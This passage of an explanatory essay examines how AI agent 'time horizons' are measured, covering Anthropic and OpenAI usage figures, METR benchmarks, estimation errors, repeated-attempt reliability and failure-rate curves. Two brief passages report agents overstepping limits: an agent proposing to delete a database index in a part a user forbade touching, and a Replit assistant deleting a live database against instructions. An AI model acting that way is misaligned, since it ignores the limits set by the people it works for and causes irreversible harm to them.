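Averaging removes most of the error in Anthropic's chart that varies randomly from one record to the next. If such errors were as large as the real differences between O*NET entries, r would be 0.5 for single records but about 0.99 for averages of 100. This is why Anthropic set a minimum of 100 records. Errors that affect a whole kind of work remain after averaging. If Claude overestimates how long debugging takes and underestimates how long legal research takes, both entries will be in the wrong place however many records they contain.

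The noise may not be entirely random either. A failed attempt often leaves a long, tangled transcript, which might lead Claude to overestimate the task's length. Long tasks would then appear to succeed less often than they do, making the line steeper and the horizon shorter.

Elsewhere in the same report, Anthropic corrected for attenuation bias when estimating how soon use of Claude would even out across US states. Correcting for noise in the measurements raised the estimate from just over two years to between four and five. For the horizon, Anthropic relied on the 100-record minimum.

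### No updated horizon yet

In January, Anthropic said it would track the effective horizon in further reports. A later Economic Index report, covering use in spring 2026, doesn't give a new horizon or success rates by task length in its main text. The 3.5-hour and 19-hour figures therefore still describe a group of mostly Claude Sonnet 4.5 users in November 2025, several model releases ago.

Repeating the calculation would be complicated because people now use Claude differently. A year before the later report, most use was conversation. Since then, much of it has moved to Claude Code and Cowork, where Claude can work on its own for hours. A blog post typically takes 13 rounds of conversation in chat or Cowork, but the typical Claude Code session that produces one contains only one human message. Anthropic also now samples use continuously instead of for one week, and it groups chat with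 Cowork in many of its results. A new chat horizon would therefore come from a different mix of sessions, and any difference from the old one could reflect changes in the products as well as the models.

A better model might not lengthen the measured horizon. Anthropic warns that users may respond to a new model by bringing it harder versions of the same O*NET tasks. The task of correcting software errors, for example, would then include harder bugs, and its success rate could stay the same.

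Anthropic has published another measure of long work by Claude, the share of the company's AI research and development work that Claude leads. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that this share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August 2026. Anthropic weights each task by the human time it would take, so a ten-hour task counts ten times as much as a one-hour task. Because the total includes work that nobody gave to Claude, the share doesn't show how often Claude succeeded at the tasks it tried.

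### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) reports how often AI agents complete the tasks that OpenAI's researchers give them. These tasks are closer to the assigned work in a benchmark than open-ended chats are, although the researchers still choose which tasks to hand over.

OpenAI estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The hours are estimates of how long the work would take a person, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

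The rates also vary widely by kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved watching a training run for problems, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs finished models for users.

*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, a September 2026 post, describes how OpenAI judged whether tasks had succeeded. An AI agent classified each task as successful or not. OpenAI counted only tasks for which it could find evidence of what actually happened, and left out those with an uncertain outcome. It changed the method for the November figures, so some of these details may no longer apply.

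Leaving out uncertain cases can change the measured success rate substantially. If OpenAI excluded one task in three and measured a success rate of 46%, the true rate could be anywhere from 31% (if all the excluded tasks failed) to 64% (if they all succeeded). Work with a clear outcome may also be easier for agents than work without one. Anthropic's classifier labels conversations whether or not there is outside evidence of the outcome, so its success rates cover more kinds of work but rest on weaker evidence.

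OpenAI's rates also count only tasks that agents completed without help. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) interprets the 25% rate for inference code to mean that agents failed three quarters of these tasks, but some of those tasks may have succeeded after a researcher stepped in. In September, OpenAI reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. If that was still true in October, when agents completed 35% of such tasks alone, the completion rate including tasks where researchers helped was more than 70%.

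Judged by unaided work, the 50% horizon at OpenAI was about 50 minutes in March and about 2.2 hours in October. These estimates come from drawing a curve like METR's through each month's two rates, with each rate placed at the middle of its band. They are rough because each curve rests on only two points, but they imply that the horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than the 3.6 months reported for leading models on METR's tasks. By November, leading models had reached a horizon of about a working week on those tasks, far longer than the horizon in use at OpenAI. At Anthropic a year earlier, by contrast, both published figures from real use were longer than the benchmark figure.

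OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, and such a change could raise the success rate without any improvement in the models. Suppose monitoring training runs and writing inference code were the only two kinds of work, with success rates fixed at 79% and 25%. Moving 43% of all tasks from inference code to monitoring would raise overall success by 23 points, as much as the whole rise in the two-to-four-hour band. A shift that large is unlikely across a whole research organisation. But monitoring was one of the uses that grew most noticeably between January and August in OpenAI's September data, so part of the increase in success probably came from researchers giving agents more of the work that agents already did well.

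## What the hours refer to

Benchmarks, usage reports and studies of AI agents give results in hours and minutes, but these can refer to human-alone time, the AI's running time or user time. User time is the time a person spends on the task when working with AI, including writing messages, reading replies and testing the result.

### One bug fix, three durations

Suppose the shop's programmer asks Claude about the double charge, and Claude works for three minutes before its first reply, five before its second and one before its third, so its running time is nine minutes. The programmer spends five minutes writing the first message, answers email while Claude works, and spends another 20 minutes reading, trying the repair and checking that the double charges have stopped, so the user time is 25 minutes. The human-alone time is still four hours.

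A faster model would shorten the nine minutes but leave the four hours unchanged. A clearer first message might save a turn, cutting both the running time and the user time. If the programmer had several agents fixing different bugs at once, their combined running time could be longer than the programmer's working day.

Time horizons and effective horizons are both measured in human-alone time, but the 15 minutes that the average chat task took with Claude are user time. Some experiments fix the user time in advance. In the pilot study in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), each participant had eight hours of "active human time" to speed up a model-training script with the help of AI.

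User time is hard to measure from records. For a study of its own staff's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, METR (2026) divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted every window in which the person typed at least one message. This method counts one short message as ten minutes and leaves out half an hour spent reading code without typing. Anthropic has Claude estimate user time from the conversation, allowing for reading and typing speeds, but Claude has no record of how long the user spends checking or reworking the result afterwards.

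### Hours for a newcomer

The contractors whose times METR uses to fit its curve are new to the code, and they earn bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts to see how contractors spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead may be one reason Fithian found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI as their length rises from 2 to 30 minutes.

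Someone who maintains a program knows where things are, what has broken before and whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. To see how much this knowledge matters, Kwa and colleagues took five issues from one of METR's own code repositories and split one of them in two. They recorded how long the maintainers took to fix each issue and had contractors attempt some of the same fixes. Maintainers then scored the contractors' work as if reviewing a colleague's. A score of 1 meant the fix was ready to use, 0.75 that it was usable with small flaws, and 0.25 that it needed changes first. The table shows the four fixes for which there are times from both groups.

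| Fix | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in a plotting step | 5 min | 81 min | 16.2 | 76 min | 1 |
| Weights in a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 93 min | 0.25 |
| One half of the split issue | 5 min | 69 min | 13.8 | 64 min | 1 |
| Comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 88 min | 0.75 |

Kwa and colleagues put the gap at 5 to 18 times. The comparison is rough because one contractor worked on a slightly different version of the task and another submitted a fix that wasn't ready to use.

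The ratios differ by more than a factor of three, but the extra time is similar in all four cases. This would happen if a newcomer needed about 80 minutes to get to know the code, however small the fix. Three of these fixes took the maintainer only five minutes, so any time spent getting to know the code would produce a large ratio.

Another small test in the same paper fits this explanation. The official times for SWE-bench Verified assume an engineer who has had a few hours to learn the code. METR had contractors try four tasks rated at under 15 minutes, which took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The geometric mean of those times was about eight times the 3.9 minutes METR had assigned to that band. Two tasks rated at one to four hours took contractors between two and three hours each, close to METR's assigned value of two hours. Being new to the code seems to lengthen short tasks by a much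 larger proportion than long ones, though the test covered only ten tasks, too few to be sure.

A 2-hour time horizon therefore means that a model has an even chance of completing work that would take two hours for someone new to the project, not for someone who knows it. METR advises readers to think of a new hire or a freelancer. A job that takes a maintainer two hours would take a newcomer 3 hours 20 minutes if the extra time is always 80 minutes. A model with a 2-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, as in the earlier example, would complete it about 39% of the time. If the newcomer instead needed 5.7 to 18.6 times as long as the maintainer, the model's chance would be between 18% and 7%.

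Kwa and colleagues also ran three models on the repository issues: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The models did worse than the maintainers' times would predict, but about as well as the contractors' times would. Writing simple comments in ten files took a maintainer five minutes, yet the models failed at it in all of about 30 runs. The models knew the tools and statistical terms that some contractors had to look up, but had trouble with the wider context of the code. Today's models are far more capable, so the failures are weak evidence of what AI can do now. The experiment is still evidence that a newcomer's hours predict a model's success better than a maintainer's do.

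Kwa and colleagues think their contractors are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which would have the opposite effect, making tasks look shorter than they are for most people. METR (2026) adds that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster still. A task rated at two hours could take an ordinary new hire longer and an expert on the project much less time.

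### Hours estimated by a model

The human-alone times in usage records are a model's estimates, so they depend on what kind of person the model assumes. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) includes the instructions for one set of estimates, in which Claude is told to assume a competent professional with the necessary skills and tools, and "all relevant context and background information."

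These estimates assume a person who already knows the project, while METR's assume a newcomer. If Claude made the same assumption for Anthropic's January report, the difference can't explain why the effective horizons are longer than the benchmark horizon, because adjusting for it would widen the gap. If 80 minutes of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 2-hour benchmark horizon were settling-in time, the horizon for someone who knew the project would be only about 40 minutes, compared with 3.5 hours in API records and 19 hours in chats. The true adjustment is probably smaller, because METR designs its tasks to need little background knowledge. It is also unclear how well Claude can estimate how long a task would take someone who knows the project, when Claude has seen the project in only one conversation.

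Anthropic checked the estimates in two ways. First, it varied the wording of the question for 1,800 conversations that users had agreed to share. The answers had correlations between 0.89 and 0.93 on a logarithmic scale, which shows that the estimates are stable but not that they are accurate.

The second check used 1,000 tasks from open-source software projects whose developers had estimated the time in advance and then recorded how long the work took. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given only the title and description of each task, while the developers knew the code. The table shows how well each set of estimates matched the recorded times. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship.

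| Who estimated | Order of tasks (rank correlation) | Length of tasks (correlation of logarithms) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shown ten examples | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Anthropic's conclusion that Claude's estimates are only slightly worse than the developers' is fair for putting tasks in order of length. The gap is larger for how long the tasks take, which an effective horizon also depends on. Squaring the correlations in the last column shows that the developers' estimates account for 45% of the variation in recorded times and Claude's account for 21%.

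Claude also overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones. If it does the same with chats, tasks that it labels as 19 hours would really take longer, and the chat horizon would be too short. Random errors in the estimates make that horizon too long. Anthropic hasn't measured either kind of error on conversations, where Claude sees the whole exchange and not just a short description, so the net effect is unknown.

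METR's study of its own staff gives some evidence about transcripts. METR used GPT-5 to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work in Claude Code sessions, and compared 34 of these estimates with estimates by staff. They were typically within a factor of two to three of each other, with a correlation of 0.83 on the logarithmic scale. METR compares this with the 0.46 for Claude and the 0.67 for developers, but those two figures measure agreement with recorded times. GPT-5's and the staff's numbers are both estimates, so they could share the same mistakes.

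In most of the 34 cases, the model's estimate was longer than the person's. METR suggests several reasons. The model tended to count work as successful if the user left without complaining, and it had no way to detect when a later session undid the work of an earlier one. Staff also specialise, so they finish their usual tasks faster than a generic engineer would. If Claude overestimates chat tasks in the same way, the effective horizons are too long.

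The average length of a chat task depends on how it is estimated. Anthropic's 2025 study put it at 1.4 hours and its January 2026 report put it at 3.1 hours, although both used conversations sampled at around the same time. The earlier study took the median estimate for each O*NET task, which reduces the influence of a few very long jobs and probably accounts for part of the difference.

### How long Claude Code runs

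Software can record running time, so no one has to estimate it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code works in each turn before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The data cover interactive sessions, in which a person is present to approve or redirect the work.

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Almost all of the change was in the longest turns. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It fell somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that this was because the number of users doubled by mid-February and people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

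Users also change how they supervise Claude as they gain experience. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can approve all actions automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions do this in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic suggests that new users rarely need to interrupt because they check each action before it happens, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong.

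Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude also stops on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it. It most often stops to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). A short turn can therefore mean that Claude stopped to let the user make a decision.

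Anthropic also looked at its own staff's use of Claude Code. From August to December 2025, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Claude judged how hard each task was and whether it succeeded.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 sessions, found that a typical session has about four turns. Each user message leads to around ten actions on average, such as reading a file or running a command. The number depends partly on the user. Messages from people whom Claude rated as experts in the task led to about 12 actions, compared with 5 for novices.

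### Why 45 minutes doesn't contradict five hours

METR estimated a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic compares this with the length of Claude Code turns, only one in a thousand of which lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Both figures can be true because the five hours are how long a person would take working without AI, while the 42 minutes are how long the agent ran. An agent that works seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes.

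The speed at which a model produces text can greatly change the running time, even when the work is the same. Anthropic offers a mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that produces text 2.5 times as fast. If writing text took up all of a 45-minute turn, the faster mode would cut it to 18 minutes. Time the agent spends waiting, such as for a slow set of tests to run, makes a turn longer.

A turn may also cover only part of a task. The double-charge job took three turns, the longest lasting five minutes, but would take a person four hours. The 99.9th percentile also depends on what people ask for. If most users request small changes, most turns will be short however capable the model is. The percentile doesn't measure success either, so a 45-minute turn may have ended in failure.

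### Whether users hold models back

Anthropic infers from the study that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than users give them. Its main argument is that the longest turns grew steadily, when they should have jumped with each new release if better models were the only cause. Some of the growth must then have had another cause. Perhaps users learned to trust the tool with bigger jobs, in which case the models could have done those jobs earlier.

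Gradual improvements to Claude Code itself would also produce steady growth, and Anthropic says the product improves daily. If they did, the agent's abilities were growing along with the length of its turns, and there need not have been any unused capacity. Later data also make the steady trend less clear. Latent Space, a newsletter on AI engineering, notes that the longest turns became longer again with the release of Claude Opus 4.6, as one would expect if better models mattered.

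The figures from Anthropic's staff are weaker evidence for an overhang. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 came out between August and December 2025. Better models would raise the success rate and reduce interventions even if users had been giving earlier models as much freedom as those models could handle. The two figures also describe different work, since the success rate covers only the hardest tasks and the number of interventions is an average over all sessions.

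Anthropic also cites METR's five-hour horizon. It says in a footnote that it doesn't try to reason across the two measures, but concludes in the main text that together they suggest users give models less freedom than the models can handle. The footnote is sounder, because the measures are in different units and a 50% horizon is a poor guide to how much freedom users should give. A user whose agent fails half the time on five-hour tasks has good reason to check its work before it finishes.

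The habits of experienced users are better evidence. They approve actions automatically about twice as often as beginners, which suggests that many beginners check more than they need to. But people who found Claude unreliable may have stopped using it long before their 750th session, so those who remain may be people whose work suits it unusually well. Experienced users also interrupt more, so part of the change is in when they supervise.

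Some users could probably let Claude run longer without worse results, but the study doesn't show how many, or how much longer. To find out, researchers would need to give the same model the same jobs with different amounts of supervision and compare the outcomes. Anthropic's records can't provide that comparison, because users chose both the jobs and when to step in.

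## Reliability over repeated attempts

A model with a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks might always complete half of them and never complete the rest, or it might have an even chance on every task each time it tries. The 50% time horizon is the same either way, but trying again after a failure only helps if the outcome varies between attempts.

### Variation between tasks and between runs

GPT-5's results fall between these extremes. Its horizon is a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. With METR's current six runs per task, a model with an even chance of success on every task would get the same result in all six runs only about 3% of the time.

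If the mixed tasks each have a 50% chance of success, about two thirds of the variation in GPT-5's results comes from differences between tasks, and the rest from differences between runs of the same task.

A similar pattern holds across METR's whole suite, where a model's runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that the figure would have been about 60% if success depended only on task length and luck. Even 60% is high, because many tasks are far too easy or too hard for a given model.

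A model with a 90% chance of succeeding at a task on each attempt would succeed on all six attempts about half the time, so six successes out of six don't prove that it will always succeed.

### Trying again, and succeeding every time

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, which matters to a user who can keep trying. Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed, which matters to a firm that needs the same task done every day. If each attempt has the same chance p and the attempts are independent, the formulas are:

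pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

For a set of tasks, the correct result comes from applying the formulas to each task and averaging the results. Applying them to the average success rate instead can give a very different answer. Suppose that, roughly as for GPT-5, a third of tasks have a 100% chance of success, a third have 50% and a third have 0%. Over five attempts, pass@5 is 1, 31/32 and 0 for the three groups, for an average of 66%. Pass^5 is 1, 1/32 and 0, for an average of 34%. The table compares this mix with a set of tasks that all have a 50% chance.

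| Attempts (k) | pass@k, mixed tasks | pass@k, all 50% | pass^k, mixed tasks | pass^k, all 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 58% | 75% | 42% | 25% |
| 5 | 66% | 97% | 34% | 3% |
| 10 | 67% | 99.9% | 33% | 0.1% |

An older result, cited in *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026), shows the same effect. On τ-bench, which simulates customer service requests, GPT-4o completed 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt and 25% in every one of eight attempts. If it had a 61% chance of completing each task on each attempt, it would have completed only about 2% of tasks all eight times.

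A failed attempt suggests that the task may be beyond the model, so a retry is less likely to succeed. Given twelve tasks from the mix above, four of each kind, the model would on average fail six on the first attempt: the four impossible ones and two of the uncertain ones. A second attempt at those six would succeed on one on average, so the chance of success drops from 50% to 17% after one failure. It falls to 10% after a second failure and 6% after a third.

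A firm that needs the task done every day can learn from successes in the same way. After one success, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 83%, and after five in a row it is 98%. A week's trial is a good way to find tasks that the model can't do consistently, but it can't show that the model can safely do a task unsupervised for a year. Even with a 99% chance of success each day, the model would have only an 8% chance of getting through 250 working days without a failure.

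Retries also lengthen the horizon. If a model has a 2-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, and a task counts as done when any of five attempts succeeds, the horizon would rise to about 18 hours, assuming that attempts are independent and tasks of the same length are equally hard. That is close to the 19 hours from Claude chats. But if runs of the same task had the same outcome as often as GPT-5's did, at every task length, the horizon would rise to only about 4 hours. Retries alone are therefore unlikely to explain the chat figure. Users can also correct Claude midway, which may let it finish tasks it would fail on every retry.

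Requiring success on every attempt shortens the time horizon. For a 50% chance of five successes in a row, the task could take a person at most about 56 minutes if runs agree with each other as often as GPT-5's do, or 13 minutes if runs are independent.

### The constant-failure-rate model

Toby Ord, a researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposed a simple explanation for why success falls as tasks get longer. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, a long task is a chain of smaller ones, and failing any of them ends the attempt. If the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task, success falls with length the way radioactivity falls with time:

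S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t, and h is the 50% time horizon, which acts as a half-life. An agent with a two-hour horizon has a 25% chance of completing a four-hour task, because it has to get through two stretches of two hours, each with a 50% chance of success.

To find the horizon for another success rate p, set S(t) equal to p and solve for t:

t = h × log₂(1/p)

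The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, because log₂(1/0.8) is 0.32. The 99% horizon is about 1/70 of the 50% horizon, because log₂(1/0.99) is 0.0145. A 2-hour horizon at 50% therefore becomes 39 minutes at 80% and less than 2 minutes at 99%. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten.

By the same ratios, high reliability lags by about six doublings, the number needed to go from 1/70 of a given length to the full length. That would have taken nearly four years at the seven-month doubling time of early 2025, and would take about 22 months at the current 3.6 months.

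Ord found that this curve fitted METR's original data about as well as the logistic curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two. But the people METR timed didn't follow it. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant rate would then predict about 6% success on 12-hour tasks, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time.

### Why the failure rate seems to fall

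Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate in February 2026. A reanalysis of METR's data had fitted a Weibull curve, which adds a number k for how the failure rate changes during a task:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and when k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. The estimated k was below 1 for every AI model, near 0.6 for most of them, and about 0.37 for people. The table shows each curve's predictions for a model with a 2-hour horizon.

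| Task length | Constant failure rate | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Logistic, slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 97% | 90% | 94% |
| 30 minutes | 84% | 74% | 77% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 6% | 20% | 23% |
| 40 hours | 0.0001% | 1.5% | 7% |

The constant-rate model predicts higher success on short tasks and far lower success on long ones. The Weibull and logistic curves fit METR's data about equally well, with the logistic slightly ahead, but they diverge at high success rates. Ord reports that the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic curve's. He slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds its account of failure more plausible, but says the data aren't enough to decide between them.

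GPT-5's 80% horizon also looks too short for a constant failure rate. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's original figures as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. With a constant failure rate and the same 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would be 44 minutes. This is weak evidence against a constant rate, because METR calculates both horizons from one logistic curve.

A falling failure rate might mean that agents that get through the early part of a task have understood it and are less likely to fail later. Ord's first paper pointed out that it could also come from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and half have a half-life of four hours. The success rate would be 48% at two hours and 13% at eight, while a constant failure rate that gave 48% at two hours would give 5% at eight. The failure rate is constant within each task,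 but it seems to fall across the mix because the longer successes come mostly from the easier tasks.

GPT-5's repeated runs show that tasks of the same length do differ this much. If all tasks had the same half-life, all six runs on a task near GPT-5's horizon would have the same outcome only 3 to 7% of the time, but METR observed this two thirds of the time. So a constant chance of failure per minute can't be the main reason GPT-5 fails these tasks. Many of them probably contain a step that it can't do.

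*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers an explanation that doesn't treat a task as a chain of steps. The Bradley–Terry method rates chess players so that the ratio of two ratings predicts who will win. If a task's rating is the time t it takes a human, and a model's rating is its 50% horizon h, the simplest version gives the model an h / (h + t) chance of success. This is METR's logistic curve with a slope of 0.69. It makes the 80% horizon a quarter of the 50% horizon, which matches the original figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (15 minutes and 59 minutes), and the 99% horizon 1/99 of the 50% horizon.

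### Newer measurements

Khanal and colleagues ran ten open-weight models (which anyone can download) on 396 tasks, with three runs per task. Average success was 76% on tasks that take people up to 5 minutes, 60% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, 51% on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours, and 52% on longer tasks.

They report that success falls faster than a constant failure rate would predict, but they measure task length in agent steps. When length is measured in human time, success falls much more slowly than a constant failure rate would predict. DeepSeek V3, for example, completed 93% of the shortest tasks. Even if all of those took the full five minutes, a constant failure rate would predict at most 17% success on tasks over two hours, and the model completed 80% of them.

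Scores on software tasks fell from 0.90 for the shortest tasks to 0.44 for the longest, but scores on document tasks fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. The scale runs from 0 to 1 and gives credit for partly finished work. Document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 actions from an agent, compared with 15 to 25 for software tasks that take people just as long. The human times are estimates, and the researchers checked them on only a sample of tasks.

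*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens tasks by inserting extra steps or joining several tasks together. The researchers tested GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, with three runs at each length. As tasks got longer, success held steady or fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The sharp drop came at shorter lengths for websites than for operating systems and databases.

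If the failure rate were constant, the first added steps would reduce the success rate by the most percentage points. A slow decline followed by a sharp drop suggests that the failure rate rises with length, the opposite of what the Weibull fits found. Both results could be right, because the studies vary task length differently. HORIZON adds steps to existing tasks, which gives the agent more to keep track of. In METR's suite, a longer task is usually a different task, and it may be easy for its length. HORIZON also measures length in subtasks instead of human hours, so its drop-off points can't be converted into time horizons.

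Wang and colleagues often found planning mistakes and forgotten instructions in the failed runs. In one example, a user tells the agent never to touch the payments part of a database, and the agent later proposes deleting an index there. An AI model labelled most of the failed runs, after the researchers compared its labels with a person's on 40 of them.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues measured consistency more directly. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model made five attempts at every task in GAIA, a set of research and file-handling problems, and in part of τ-bench. For each task, the researchers calculated (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeeded, and averaged the results. A task that a model always completes or always fails scores 1, and one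 that it completes about half the time scores close to 0. The mix of tasks in the earlier table would score about 0.67.

Consistency was modest for all the models, and the newest did not reliably do better on both benchmarks. Over the two years, a broader reliability score that included consistency improved much less than accuracy. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that large models have more ways to approach a task, so their runs differ more. Small models may also score well partly because the measure gives a perfect score to a model that fails every time.

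The same study also found that many models that could handle a request did worse when the researchers reworded it without changing its meaning. Identical reruns don't show this variation. A firm's daily task will rarely have exactly the same wording and data each time, so pass^k from identical runs may overstate how often the firm will succeed.

### Why there is no 99% horizon yet

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that even the 80% horizons are about ten times too long. The horizon is shorter for a task picked at random than for one of average difficulty for its length, because at high success rates a few very hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. By the post's calculation, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an 80% horizon of 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty, but only 0.8 minutes for random ones.

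METR researchers replied in the comments that their curve already reflects this variation, because they fit it to the results of every task, easy or hard. The post's author conceded that METR's figure isn't for tasks of average difficulty. A statistician who works with METR had also built a statistical model for random tasks, and its 80% horizons for recent AI models were about twice as long as METR's. The statistician guesses that the two statistical models differ mainly in how they treat tasks whose human completion times are only estimated, since an error in the estimate looks like a difference in difficulty.

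According to METR's note on the method's limits, measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length. This matches a standard rule in statistics: after 300 successes in 300 independent trials, you can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. If each band covered one doubling of task length, from one second to 30 hours, the suite would need about 5,000 tasks, compared with 228 in Time Horizon 1.1. The tasks have to be varied because a model might fail on a kind of task that the suite doesn't include.

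The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% of them had faulty scoring programs or impossible instructions, no model could get above 98%, and METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at about the same pace as the 50% and 80% horizons. The 80% trend is weak evidence for this because it isn't independent of the 50% trend. The length of these horizons is even less certain than their growth rate. For a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 99% horizon would be about 35 minutes with a constant failure rate, 12 minutes on a logistic curve with a slope of 0.6, and 2 minutes on a Weibull curve with k = 0.6.

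### Work that needs high reliability

METR's note says that tasks where failures are costly and hard to detect are worth automating only if the success rate is at least 98%. Rabanser and colleagues similarly distinguish agents that assist a person from agents that act alone. A coding assistant that fails one time in ten can still be useful because a programmer reviews its work, but a customer service agent with the same failure rate would give refunds to the wrong people.

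The number of repetitions matters too. If the shop's billing program used an AI model to prepare 10,000 invoices a month, a 99% success rate would still leave 100 wrong. Some failures can't be undone. Rabanser and colleagues mention an incident in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

Safety standards in other industries are much stricter. US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and the strictest level of an international standard for safety equipment requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000. These limits cover only dangerous failures, so they aren't directly comparable with a task success rate.

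### When trying and checking pays

Most office work has no such requirement, and a person can check the result. Let D be the cost of doing a task oneself and c the cost of one AI attempt, including the time to check it. If a person tries the AI once and does the task alone if it fails, the expected cost is c + (1 − p)D. This is less than D when p exceeds c/D.

With up to k attempts, stopping at the first success, the expected cost is:

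c × (average number of attempts made) + (1 − pass@k) × D

Suppose fixing the double charge would take the shop's programmer four hours, each attempt with the model takes 30 minutes of the programmer's time, and the model's fees are negligible. The table compares bugs that each have a 50% chance of being fixed with the mix of bugs whose chances are 100%, 50% or 0%.

| Attempts allowed | Expected time, all 50% | Expected time, mixed tasks |
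|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 h | 4 h |
| 1 | 2 h 30 min | 2 h 30 min |
| 2 | 1 h 45 min | 2 h 25 min |
| 3 | 1 h 23 min | 2 h 28 min |
| 5 | 1 h 6 min | 2 h 42 min |

The first attempt saves an hour and a half in both cases. In the mixed case, a second attempt saves only five more minutes, and a third takes more time than it saves. Another attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above c/D, which is 12.5% here. In the mixed case, that chance is 17% after one failure and 10% after two.

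Running five attempts at once would be worse for the programmer. Checking all five would take two and a half hours, and there would still be a 34% chance of having to do the four-hour job. The expected time would be 3 hours 53 minutes, only seven minutes less than doing the job alone.

Faster checking makes more attempts worthwhile. If automatic tests cut the time spent on each attempt to two minutes, the programmer could reasonably try up to six times. Short tasks leave less time for repeated attempts. If a ten-minute job takes five minutes to describe and check, the AI has to succeed more than half the time to save time on average.

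The programmer can also miss mistakes when checking the AI's work. Suppose they try the AI once, overlook one faulty repair in ten, and need 40 hours to fix the damage from each one missed. The expected time rises from 2 hours 30 minutes to 4 hours 18 minutes, so it would be better not to use the AI, even though it fixes half of these bugs.

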